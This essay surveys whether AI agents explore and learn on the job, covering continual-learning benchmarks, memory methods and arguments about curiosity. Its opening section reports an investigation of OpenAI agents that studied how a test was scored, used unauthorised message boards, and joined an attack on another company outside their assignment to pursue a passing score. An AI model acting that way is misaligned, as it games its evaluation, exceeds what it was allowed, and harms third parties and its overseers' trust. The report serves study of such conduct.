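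For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding how the test was scored, and less interested in stealing answers. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw couldn't be used to get the result. These agents had found another way to produce the answer, but after reading a paper about the test, they expected the scorer to check how they got it as well. OpenAI ran no such check, so they would have passed if they had submitted their answers.

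The agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking another company was outside their assignment. They joined in because they expected the attack to help with the scoring problem and were generally inclined to help the other agents.

The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to read most of them, though they warn that these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

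### Curiosity or a passing score

This was arguably curiosity. The agents formed hypotheses about how something worked and ran experiments to test them. Some experiments risked ruining the task of the agent that ran them, and the other agents gained only information. An agent that discovered the messages wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning. The exclamation is weak evidence of curiosity, since a model can write excitedly about anything and the discovery was useful to it. But the experiments are evidence that the agents chose some actions for what they would reveal.

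The agents wanted to know about the scorer because it decided whether they passed. Those that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. One of the main organising agents had hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the test. The agents it sent to look broke into a large, unfamiliar system with plenty left to discover. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as we would expect of an agent that wanted information for a purpose.

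The evidence on this last point isn't strong. METR notes that the organiser's transcript ended soon afterwards, so the organiser may have run out of time. Activity around Hugging Face also fell sharply on 12 July, partly because the agents weren't finding anything useful about the scorer. But a large share of them had stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control shut them down.

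The agents are probably best described as curious in the service of a goal. Amayuelas and colleagues would call this task-driven curiosity if the agents' predictions about the scorer also improved, but nobody measured that. The agents didn't choose their question freely, because it arose from their task, but they did depart from the task. OpenAI had asked them to show that a particular flaw could be exploited, and they pursued a passing score instead. They treated the measure of success as the goal, and then chose subgoals that nobody had authorised. This account is a poorer fit for some agents, which gave up what chance they had of passing so that others could learn something. That looks more like cooperation than curiosity or the pursuit of their own score.

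Several experiments could help to tell curiosity from the pursuit of a score, all of them in a properly sealed copy of the environment.

- Tell the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. An agent that wants to pass will submit its answer and stop. An agent that is curious about the scorer may keep investigating, at least while that costs it little.
- Give similar agents tasks that they can solve. If they rarely look into the scorer, the behaviour depends on being stuck.
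- Offer two unfamiliar systems that are equally easy to examine, only one of which could affect the score. A curious agent should sometimes examine the other one.
- Take away the task and the score altogether, and see whether anything still gets investigated.

Training records would help too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If agents took up studying scorers only after doing so had raised their rewards, the pursuit of a score would be the natural explanation for how the habit began. It wouldn't fully explain why the habit continued, because a model that learned to investigate when rewarded for it might keep investigating where there is no reward. Researchers would still need to run the experiments.

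These agents also contrast oddly with the earlier ones that left a planted solution unopened in their own working directory. The models and tasks differed greatly, so any explanation is tentative, but the earlier agents mostly had a normal way to proceed, while many of the agents at OpenAI did not. Agents may explore much more when their usual approach fails. If so, an employer would see little exploration in routine work and a lot, possibly unwelcome, when an agent gets stuck.

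### Limits that developers set on purpose

Developers have good reasons to limit exploration. The simplest is that every file an agent opens takes time and computing power, which is partly why Cursor's team penalizes extra tool calls during training. Exploration can also breach confidentiality, since an agent that opened whatever looked interesting in an accounts office would eventually see employees' salaries. An agent that tries things out can also do damage, possibly to a company that had nothing to do with its work.

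Even rare damage can outweigh the benefits. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar script, opening it saved an expected 7.2 minutes over a year, which is worth £2.40 if an hour of office time costs £20. Suppose there is also a 1 in 5,000 chance that the agent runs something it shouldn't have touched and causes £20,000 of damage. The expected cost is £4, so the developer would be right to forbid opening the script. The result changes if the agent may read the script but not run it, so a careful developer might let the agent look at files but restrict its actions.

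These limits make it difficult to judge what an agent could do without them. Any attempts that permissions block will appear in the log, and a limit in the prompt is easy to test by changing the prompt. Restraint that comes from training is harder to recognise, because an agent that has learned to wait for instructions will sit idle, and so will one that can't think of anything to do. Sometimes the experimenter sets the limit. None of the agents in Szeider's 18 runs tried to explore the internet, but Szeider had blocked all outside actions for safety, so we can't tell whether they would have tried otherwise.

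*Read and Ignore* provides some evidence that agents aren't always idle because they are unable to act. The agents said that they needed an instruction in 32.4% of the open-ended runs with public-service records, but in only 1.2% of runs in an empty sandbox. They seem to have waited for instructions because the records were somebody else's, as a sensible new employee might. But a prompt that named the material and still left the task open hardly changed what they did. Nine of the models produced something in 19% of runs with that prompt, compared with 17% without it.

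In the potion game, by contrast, trying another potion was harmless and the rules allowed it, so no restriction in the game explains why GPT-5 kept making the same one. Training might explain it, if it taught the model to prefer a sure success to an uncertain attempt, but the model would still have failed to explore where exploring was safe.

An office could start by giving its agent written permission to look through the ledger when it has nothing else to do. If the agent then opens "suspense 2", it was already able to explore but was holding back. If it doesn't, the cause could be a habit from training or a real inability, and more permission won't help. Developers could then train a copy of the agent with a method like LaMer and see how quickly it starts exploring in offices it has never seen.

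## What learning on the job involves and how much of it AI systems do

Suppose the new employee in the accounts office is reconciling the March bank statement and finds a payment of £412.50 with no invoice. She notices she doesn't know what it is. She searches the ledger and asks a colleague, who thinks it may be a refund, so she tries matching it against the entries in a holding account called "suspense 2". The statement then balances and the card company's records agree, so she judges the explanation is right. She remembers where card refunds go. In April, when a customer's deposit goes missing, she starts by looking for another holding account.

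That is six steps: notice a gap, seek information, try something, judge the result, keep the lesson, and apply it elsewhere. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, she completes all six $0.9^6 = 53\%$ of the time. If she keeps only one lesson in five and the other steps still work 90% of the time, she completes all six only 12% of the time. So an agent that investigates very well can still learn little on the job if it keeps few of its lessons.

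Judging the result is harder in an office than in most tests of agents. A player can see when a game level is over, but a ledger can balance for the wrong reason, such as two refunds happening to be for the same amount. A good memory makes such a mistake worse, because the agent will repeat it every month.

### Curiosity and learning in human workers

Most of the evidence that curious people learn more at work comes from surveys. *Field Investigation of the Relationship Among Adult Curiosity, Workplace Learning, and Job Performance* (Reio and Wiswell, 2000) studied 233 employees in service industries. The more curious employees tended to learn more about how their workplace ran, and those who had learned more tended to perform better. *Curiosity Adapted the Cat* (Harrison, Sluss and Ashforth, 2011) studied people starting new jobs. Newcomers who scored higher on specific curiosity, the wish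 to answer a particular question, sought more information. Those who scored higher on diversive curiosity, a general desire for novelty, tended to see their new situation more positively.

Both studies show only correlation. An employee with a patient manager might ask more questions and also learn more for other reasons, such as better training. We can't conclude that making a worker more curious would make them better at the job.

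Matthias Gruber, Bernard Gelman and Charan Ranganath (2014) came closer to a causal test in *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit*. Volunteers rated how curious they were about the answers to trivia questions. Later, while they waited for each answer, they saw a photograph of a face. In a surprise test, they recalled about 71% of the answers they had been very curious about and 54% of the others. This difference may arise because people are more curious about subjects they already know, which are also easier to remember. But the volunteers also recognised slightly more of the faces they had seen while curious (about 42% compared with 38%), and the faces had nothing to do with the questions. This suggests that curiosity itself helps memory a little, at least in a laboratory.

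Curiosity may help people remember a lesson as well as find it. An AI agent's notes file stores dull facts as reliably as interesting ones, but the agent still has to decide which facts are worth storing.

### Keeping everything in the context window

*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* calls an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates while in use. An agent with a notes file could meet that definition, so it is more useful to ask how well each way of keeping experience works.

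The simplest way is never to end the session. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out the optimistic case for this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become worth their pay, and a long enough context window could hold all six months. Patel doubts this will work, partly because it needs so much storage.

For each token in its context, a language model keeps a set of numbers, called the key-value cache, that it uses when producing later tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache grows by 320 KB per token. Training, by contrast, fitted 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

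$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits per token}$$

320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, so the model uses roughly 35 million times as much storage for a token in its context as for a token in its training data. If the accounts office produces 50,000 tokens of relevant text every working day, it produces about 6 million in six months. The cache for those tokens would take up around 2 TB, compared with 140 GB for the model's weights.

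The ratio compares storage, not learning. The model computes the cache from the text, so the cache can't contain more about the office than the text and the model do together. Six months of plain text would fit in a few dozen megabytes. Newer methods also shrink the cache, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. The comparison does show why training has to discard most details and keep patterns. Patel argues that this compression helps a learner generalise, which a complete record doesn't do by itself.

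### Notes and skill libraries

Text takes little space to store, so an agent can keep its experience on disk and load only what it needs. It can keep facts and advice in notes, and save procedures, such as a script that matches card refunds to bank payments, in a skill library.

*CLIN (2023)*, from the Allen Institute for AI, was an early agent that improved through a memory outside its weights. It played ScienceWorld, a text game with tasks such as growing a plant. With repeated trials of the same task, it beat Reflexion by 23 percentage points. The memory also helped it apply lessons elsewhere, raising its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks.

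Patel doesn't think an agent can build up new skills by writing itself notes. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once, write down what went wrong, and pass the notes to another beginner. The analogy fits skills that are hard to put into words. It fits an accounts office less well, because a note like "card refunds go to suspense 2" contains most of what there is to learn, and a stored script can carry out a procedure without anyone relearning it. *CLIN*'s improvement on new tasks also suggests his claim is too strong.

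An agent that relies on notes can also forget. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) point out that old and new experiences have to share limited room in the context window, so the difficulty is now finding the right memory rather than updating the weights. After a year, the agent in the accounts office might have 2,000 notes and load ten at a time. If it searches for "carriage" and gets ten recent notes about delivery charges, the note about the haulier is still on the disk but has no effect on the next invoice.

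A stored lesson can also lower an agent's performance when the agent applies it to the wrong kind of work. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning (2026)* tested this on code repair, using tasks from several recurring families. The agent averaged 0.816 when it retrieved only skills from the same family as the task, and 0.713 when it used one memory for everything. In a further test with 27 series of tasks in random order, the agent with separate memories scored 0.063 higher than the agent with a shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory therefore led to a score 0.008 lower than never updating the memory at all.

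### Changing the weights without losing the old

Researchers first described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam (2026)*. A network that multiplies its input by a single weight, $w$, can show how it happens. Suppose that for an input of 1, the old task needs an output of 2 and the new task needs 5. Training on the new task alone moves $w$ from 2 to 5, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 3 because nothing in the new data penalises it.

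Training on a mix of old and new examples, known as replay, would give $w = 3.5$, which is wrong by 1.5 on both tasks. Adding a second weight that is active only during the new task solves the problem, because the first can stay at 2 while the second adds 3. Real networks have billions of weights and can often fit both old and new material, but training has to include something that preserves the old.

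Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds weights in this way. It leaves a large matrix of weights $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, training changes only about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many. A company could keep one such adapter for each customer, so that one customer's habits didn't appear in another's work. Transformer notes that the method works for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

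Other designs build the updates into the model. Google's Titans runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model, and the small network changes its own weights when it meets surprising input. This rule might handle noise poorly, since the random digits of a bank reference are always surprising. Google's Nested Learning uses layers that change at different speeds, so that fast layers can take in new information while slow ones keep the old. The computer scientist Bing Liu told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Google tested it on a model called HOPE, which had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in real workplaces.

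### Distilling a session and rehearsing it

Even with less forgetting, developers would still have to work out what to train the model on. Training it to reproduce the text of a working day would mostly teach it to recite that text. Reinforcement learning would need a reward and many attempts at the same task. As Patel points out, a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same coding problem at once, but a business can't negotiate with the same haulier a thousand times to see what works.

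Patel's preferred solution is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. At the end of a session, the copy with the session in its context acts as the teacher. The student is the same model without that context. The student attempts a task, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. In symbols, training reduces

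$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the student's output, $c$ is the context from the session, $\theta$ is the student's weights, $\theta_0$ is the teacher's, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the teacher has the note about the haulier in its context and gives "cost of goods" a probability of 0.95, while the student gives it 0.10. Training raises the student's probability, and eventually the student should choose the right account without the note.

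The method needs no outside score, and it corrects individual tokens, whereas the reward in *Qwen-CUA* gave every step of an attempt the same credit. Once the student makes a mistake, however, the rest of its attempt follows from it, and the teacher's advice becomes less useful. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onwards.

A more basic difficulty is that the student copies the teacher's errors. If the agent wrongly concluded during the session that "suspense 2" holds payroll corrections, distillation would put that error into the weights, where it is harder to find and delete than a line in a file. Patel imagines a user giving a week's work a thumbs-up before the model learns from it, but a satisfied user may not know about a mistaken assumption behind a result that happened to be right.

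His more speculative proposal is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace, practises in it, and updates its weights. His example is EfficientZero, a system that could probably beat a novice human at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of play. It played dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one, so it got far more practice from the same two hours.

An agent could rehearse many difficult reconciliations this way. But it builds the simulated office from what it already knows, so it can't discover by rehearsing that staff wait for the warehouse's email. If it has misunderstood the coding rule, it will practise applying the rule wrongly. Rehearsal could therefore improve an agent's skill with known procedures much more than its knowledge of the office, which it still has to get by looking and asking.

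### What companies have released

Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, is the best-known product that learns from use by changing its weights. Patel says it handles over 400 million requests a day and learns to predict which edits programmers accept. The model learns only a little from each example, but Cursor can make up for this with many examples because every user supplies them for the same task.

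The size of that pool also keeps the method from teaching a model about one workplace. If a company's 50 programmers each make 400 requests a day, they supply 20,000 requests, or 0.005% of the total. If their habits differ from everyone else's, training on the pool will mostly teach the model what everyone else does. The same would happen with the haulier's invoices if an accounting model learned from thousands of offices that put haulage under carriage. Patel says he hasn't yet seen models learn different kinds of things for different users in this way.

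Companies can already pay to train a model on their own data. For example, Google's Vertex AI lets customers use LoRA to adapt Gemini models, according to Transformer. But people still have to collect the examples and decide when to train, so this is more like sending an employee on a course than learning on the job.

The widely used agents store their experience as text. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, describes memory and skill features in Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. The developers set up the storage procedure, and the agent can choose what to store and reuse. Transformer reported early in 2026 that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" that year, but the year's test results were more mixed.

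### Measuring the benefit of experience

A rising score over a series of tasks doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. A high score doesn't either, because the agent may have known how to do them all along. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every problem. Their measure, normalised gain, is

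$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,\text{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{sl}}}$$

where $\bar{r}^{\,\text{sf}}$ is the average reward with experience, $\bar{r}^{\,\text{sl}}$ is the average reward without it, and $r_{\max}$ is the maximum.

Each of the benchmark's six tasks is a series of problems that share a hidden structure. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent gets up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it didn't need. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks are forecasting furniture sales, mapping radio channels, playing poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase, and estimating patients'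 survival from a series of medical studies.

On the database task, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a reward of 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without it. Its gain was therefore $(0.551 - 0.205)/(1 - 0.205)$, or about 44%. The table gives average gains over all six tasks, in percent. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each problem.

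| Model | Full record in context | Notes | Mem0 | ACE | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | – | – | 23.9 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 14.6 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – | – | – |

All these systems did better on average with experience than without it, and none of them changed its weights. That is good evidence that an agent with fixed weights can learn the peculiarities of an unfamiliar setting.

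Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the record works better than dedicated memory systems, which is true of the best system but not of every comparison. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full record, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, notes gained slightly more, a difference within the margin of error. The series were also short enough to suit the full record. The longest had 120 problems, whereas a job can last for years.

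The best gain, 25.4%, is better than it sounds, because no learner could reach the maximum on either task except by luck. To get the maximum on the database task, an agent would have to answer even the first question without making a query. The maximum in poker comes from a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the start. Scores from people doing the same tasks would be a better comparison.

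### How experience goes wrong

The gains varied widely between tasks. Sonnet 4.6 with notes captured 75% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting, the most of any system. In poker, the same model won about 1 big blind (a standard bet) per hand with notes and 2.6 without them. The opponents changed style several times, so notes that helped against one style may have been wrong for the next.

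Some failures came from judging results badly. In the sales task, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. A year later it decided it had underestimated the same product and forecast growth of 16% a year, from 321 to 580. By then it had several years of experience, but it let the latest result override that experience.

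Another agent had the information it needed in its notes but didn't use it. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of studies that each measured different things. By the fifteenth study, it had seen data on family history and cognitive tests. That study lacked those measurements, and the agent dismissed 28 of the groups as belonging to "a different study schema". It gave those 28 the same estimates and earned a reward of 0.005 out of 1. More curiosity wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the agent already had the information.

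Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, examined how much the relation between tasks matters. They designed series of tasks so that part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working could be reused later, and compared them with ordinary series where such reuse wasn't guaranteed. The tasks covered coding, research, and language understanding and reasoning. They also built a memory system, MemProbe, that stores past interactions, insights and skills but filters out unreliable experiences.

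The ordinary series hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled series showed more clearly which designs picked up new lessons. On the ordinary series and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. A good memory can therefore look useless in a test built from unrelated tasks, and closely related tasks can make it look more useful than it would be in a job where each day's work has little to do with the last.

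*ContinualSkillBench* tested models on 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains. It similarly found that working through the subtasks in order generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely between models and domains.

### Newer models and a head start

*Continual Learning Bench* tested models released between December 2025 and April 2026. Qin, Deng and colleagues (*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, 2026) ran a similar comparison in November with some newer models. Each agent worked through nine series of three to five machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes per problem by default. One copy of the agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, and the other started fresh each time.

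Qin and colleagues scored the final solutions from 0 to 100. They also measured efficiency by averaging the best score so far over the whole time allowed, so finding a good solution earlier raised this measure. The table shows how many points experience added.

| Model | Gain in efficiency | Gain in final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
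| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience mostly gave agents a head start. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the agents with experience led their fresh copies by an average of 24 points, but by the end they led by 1.2. When the researchers removed the advantages of a quicker and better first solution, every agent with experience did slightly worse than its fresh copy.

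The smaller efficiency gains are uncertain because most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, the efficiency gains varied by up to 7.1 points. They call this variation small compared with the overall effects, but it is larger than the gain for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.4 and almost as large as the gain for Opus 5.

They also tested whether the content of the memories mattered. Before each problem in one series, a fresh agent received cards that summarised lessons from earlier problems in that series, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. For three of the four models compared in detail, relevant cards improved the first solution more than irrelevant ones did but made the search less efficient. The reverse was true for Sonnet 4.6. The final solutions were about equally good with either kind of card, except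 that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with the relevant ones. Very specific advice sometimes led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of model.

These results are consistent with the larger gains in *Continual Learning Bench*, because the two studies tested different kinds of knowledge. A strong model already knows a lot about forecasting, and in half an hour it can work out most of what an earlier project would have taught it. But it can't infer from general knowledge that a particular database stores some prices in cents. Much of what an employee learns in an accounts office consists of details specific to that office, so experience there may help more than it helped Opus 5 with forecasting.

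### Tests that resemble jobs

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to a real job. More than 50 professionals, including accountants, wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that represent successive assignments in the same role. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a faulty counter, repairs the older version, checks its security, and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments reuse findings from earlier ones. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and to pass, it must meet every requirement the grader checks, an average of 27 per level.

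Seventeen combinations of model and scaffold took the exam. Their weights stayed fixed, but they kept their memories and skills from task to task. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one submission per level. It passed 47.7% when it got a hint about the type of mistake and a second try after a failed submission. The scaffold made a large difference, since with the same six models and a second try, Hermes-Agent averaged 28.2% and OpenClaw 16.8%.

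With a second try, Opus 5 passed the first level of 86% of tasks and completed all five levels of 23%. This drop is little evidence that it failed to build on its experience, because a task ends at the first failed level and every later level counts as failed, so the pass rate can't rise even for an agent that learns well. Counting only the tasks where it reached the level in question, Opus 5 passed the second level 66% of the time, the third 69%, the fourth 85% and the fifth 70%. Those rates don't decline overall, but the tasks that remain may also be the ones that suit the model best.

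The effect of the hint is also hard to separate from the effect of the second try, because an agent might have passed on a second try without a hint. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take another comparison, in which the agent loses its memories and skills before each task and everything else stays the same.

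## Whether the lack of curiosity and autonomy blocks human-level learning

Several researchers believe AI won't learn as people do until it can direct its own learning, and one conference paper attributes much of the problem to a lack of curiosity. The full argument needs four premises, but few of its supporters state them all.

1. Competence in many jobs depends on information that is local, scarce, and available only on the job.
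2. Getting this information requires a worker to choose what to find out and how.
3. Current AI systems don't do this adequately.
4. Nobody can supply it from outside, whether through engineering, instructions, broader training, or experience pooled from other workplaces.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For example, if a manager could tell an agent everything it needed to know, the agent's lack of curiosity would be inconvenient but wouldn't block human-level learning. The premises don't cover memory, which is a separate obstacle.

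### Who holds which premise

Dupoux and colleagues come closest to holding all four premises. They argue that a system in use keeps encountering cases that weren't in its training data, and that more training data can't solve this because there are so many kinds of rare events and the world keeps changing. They also complain that a model that only observes can't choose its own data, which supports the premise about choosing. They are more moderate about outside help, calling fine-tuning a model for its intended use a first step in the right direction but objecting that it takes a lot of human work and may not succeed.

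Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximation. This supports the premises that some information is available only on the job and that broader training can't replace it. On the second point, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". But if the hypothesis is right, an agent must keep learning whether or not it chooses what to learn, so the hypothesis does little to support the premise about choosing.

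Dwarkesh Patel, the best-known advocate of the view that AI needs to learn on the job, bases his case mainly on data efficiency and retention, not on curiosity. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference. His figures give a ratio of 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion, both still very large. Even a very curious system would make little progress in an office if it learned this slowly from each observation, because it might see a particular mistake only twice a year.

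Patel wants AI to learn in a self-directed way. But in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) would also accept a system that learns from "semantic feedback" and can apply the lesson elsewhere. Semantic feedback is an explanation in words, like a colleague's remark about the haulier. By this standard, an agent that learned very well from being told things could be good enough without any curiosity.

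Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, Transformer reports. Their interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast is titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Dupoux and colleagues also cite him as suggesting that making models larger may be bringing diminishing returns. He therefore agrees that current systems fall short, and doubts that scaling up present methods will be enough to fix them.

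Dutta uses the strongest wording in a 2025 conference paper, *Curiosity-Driven Learning and Autonomous Skill Acquisition*, where he calls the absence of genuine curiosity and autonomous learning a "fundamental barrier" to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. He supports this with a citation to Bostrom's 2014 work but gives no argument. He then proposes a curious system and reports that it acquired skills 267% faster than the alternatives, without saying how many skills it learned or how many times he ran the experiment. He also states a theorem that such a system will eventually master every learnable skill, but his proof sketch assumes that its curiosity about unmastered skills persists and that its learning mechanisms work. Even if the figures are right, they show only that curiosity helped this system. To show that a lack of curiosity is a barrier, Dutta would also have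 to show that nothing else could do the same job.

### Work that nobody can replay

Patel's best argument for the importance of scarce, local information starts from the fact that agents have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming and mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he suggests that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable. Reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Developers can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon will block a thousand bots that try the same checkout. Developers can build imitations of Slack and Gmail for agents to practise on, although this took a lot of labour as of mid-2026.

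Nobody can build such a copy of an election, a court case or a new business. The result may take years, and a candidate can't rerun the same election with one speech changed to see whether that speech made the difference.

A little arithmetic shows why repetition matters so much. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then learning whether it succeeded provides, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

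Learning whether a single attempt succeeded gives at most one bit of information, when success and failure are equally likely. For a kind of business that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it gives about 0.08 bits. A thousand simulated attempts would give about 80 bits, but a founder gets one attempt. Long tasks yield even less information relative to the work done. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that the longest chains of reasoning yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

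People need so few attempts because they learn from more than the final result. A founder also learns which customers complained, why a supplier left, and what the bank manager said when she refused the loan. Most of this information comes in words, without a score. An agent that could learn efficiently from such ambiguous experience wouldn't need to replay the business, and Patel concludes that an AI needs this ability.

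AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of practice environments will produce an agent that is good at solving problems in general, including learning quickly within a session. According to Patel, a successful agent placed in Texas politics in 1948 would give Lyndon Johnson advice on winning his Senate seat that was better than his own judgement, and one given $100 million in 2002 would build SpaceX.

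Patel calls it an open empirical question whether training will generalise that far. As a sign that it won't, he cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model can get worse if developers train it with short contexts and then run it with long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into this. The remark is weak evidence, because a model that has trouble with longer texts than it was trained on may still handle new kinds of task well. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence, and they support the companies' view, even if the models had practised on similar games.

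*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* raises a further objection to the bet. A model that learns from its context is limited by the range of hypotheses it can consider, so a longer context won't help if the truth lies far outside that range. This could be a serious problem for an agent trying to develop a new science, but in an accounts office the truth is usually peculiar without being hard to conceive. Any model that knows bookkeeping can consider that a haulier's invoices might go under cost of goods.

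Making models larger wouldn't solve the problem either, Patel argues, because of a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is a model's average error in predicting text, $N$ is its number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other letters are constants. Adding weights shrinks only the middle term. If developers choose size and data to minimize error for their computing budget, the middle term is $\beta/\alpha$ times as large as the last one. Even an infinitely large model would then need $1/(1+\beta/\alpha)^{1/\beta}$ as much data to reach the same error. With the published values of about 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$, that is about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to 10. The gap between models and people is at least several thousand times larger than this saving.

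However, the formula describes pretraining, and it doesn't measure how fast an agent learns from its context on the job. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, although its pretraining was presumably as inefficient as any other model's. Patel acknowledges that efficiency within a session has been improving. His figures show that developers can't cheaply train a model for every office in advance, but a trained model may still learn quickly once it starts work in one.

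Even if the companies win their bet, the premise about local information will still be true, because an agent can't learn from training data where one office keeps its card refunds. A successful agent would start work without that information and find it quickly, which would refute the premise that AI systems don't find such information adequately.

The premise also matters more for some jobs than for others. Patel concedes that common tasks are easy to train for, and that wasteful training can pay off because a company spreads its cost over billions of sessions. A bank teller's work was predictable enough for machines to take over much of it long ago. Patel places software engineering among the jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, and says he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. In a reply to him on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, one reader gave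 an anecdote about a designer who left a team and took with him what he had learned in over 1,000 hours of conversation. The reader expected the replacement to need 6 to 12 months to become as productive.

### Whether a diligent worker could do without curiosity

A worker with no interest in accounting could learn a good deal about an office by following sensible procedures. She could compare each new entry with the last six from the same supplier, write down every correction, and ask about every account with an unclear name, which would lead her to "suspense 2" in her first week.

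She couldn't ask about everything. If the office has 2,000 accounts, suppliers and customers, and each question takes five minutes, asking about them all would take 167 hours of her colleagues' time. She can calculate which questions are worth asking, even if the subject doesn't interest her. Suppose she is 90% sure that the haulier's invoices belong under carriage, the haulier sends 72 a year, and each mistake takes ten minutes to correct. If she doesn't ask, the expected time spent on corrections over a year is 0.1 × 72 × 10 = 72 minutes, so a five-minute question is worthwhile. For the monthly rent, where the chance of error is 0.1%, the expected time is about seven seconds, so she shouldn't ask.

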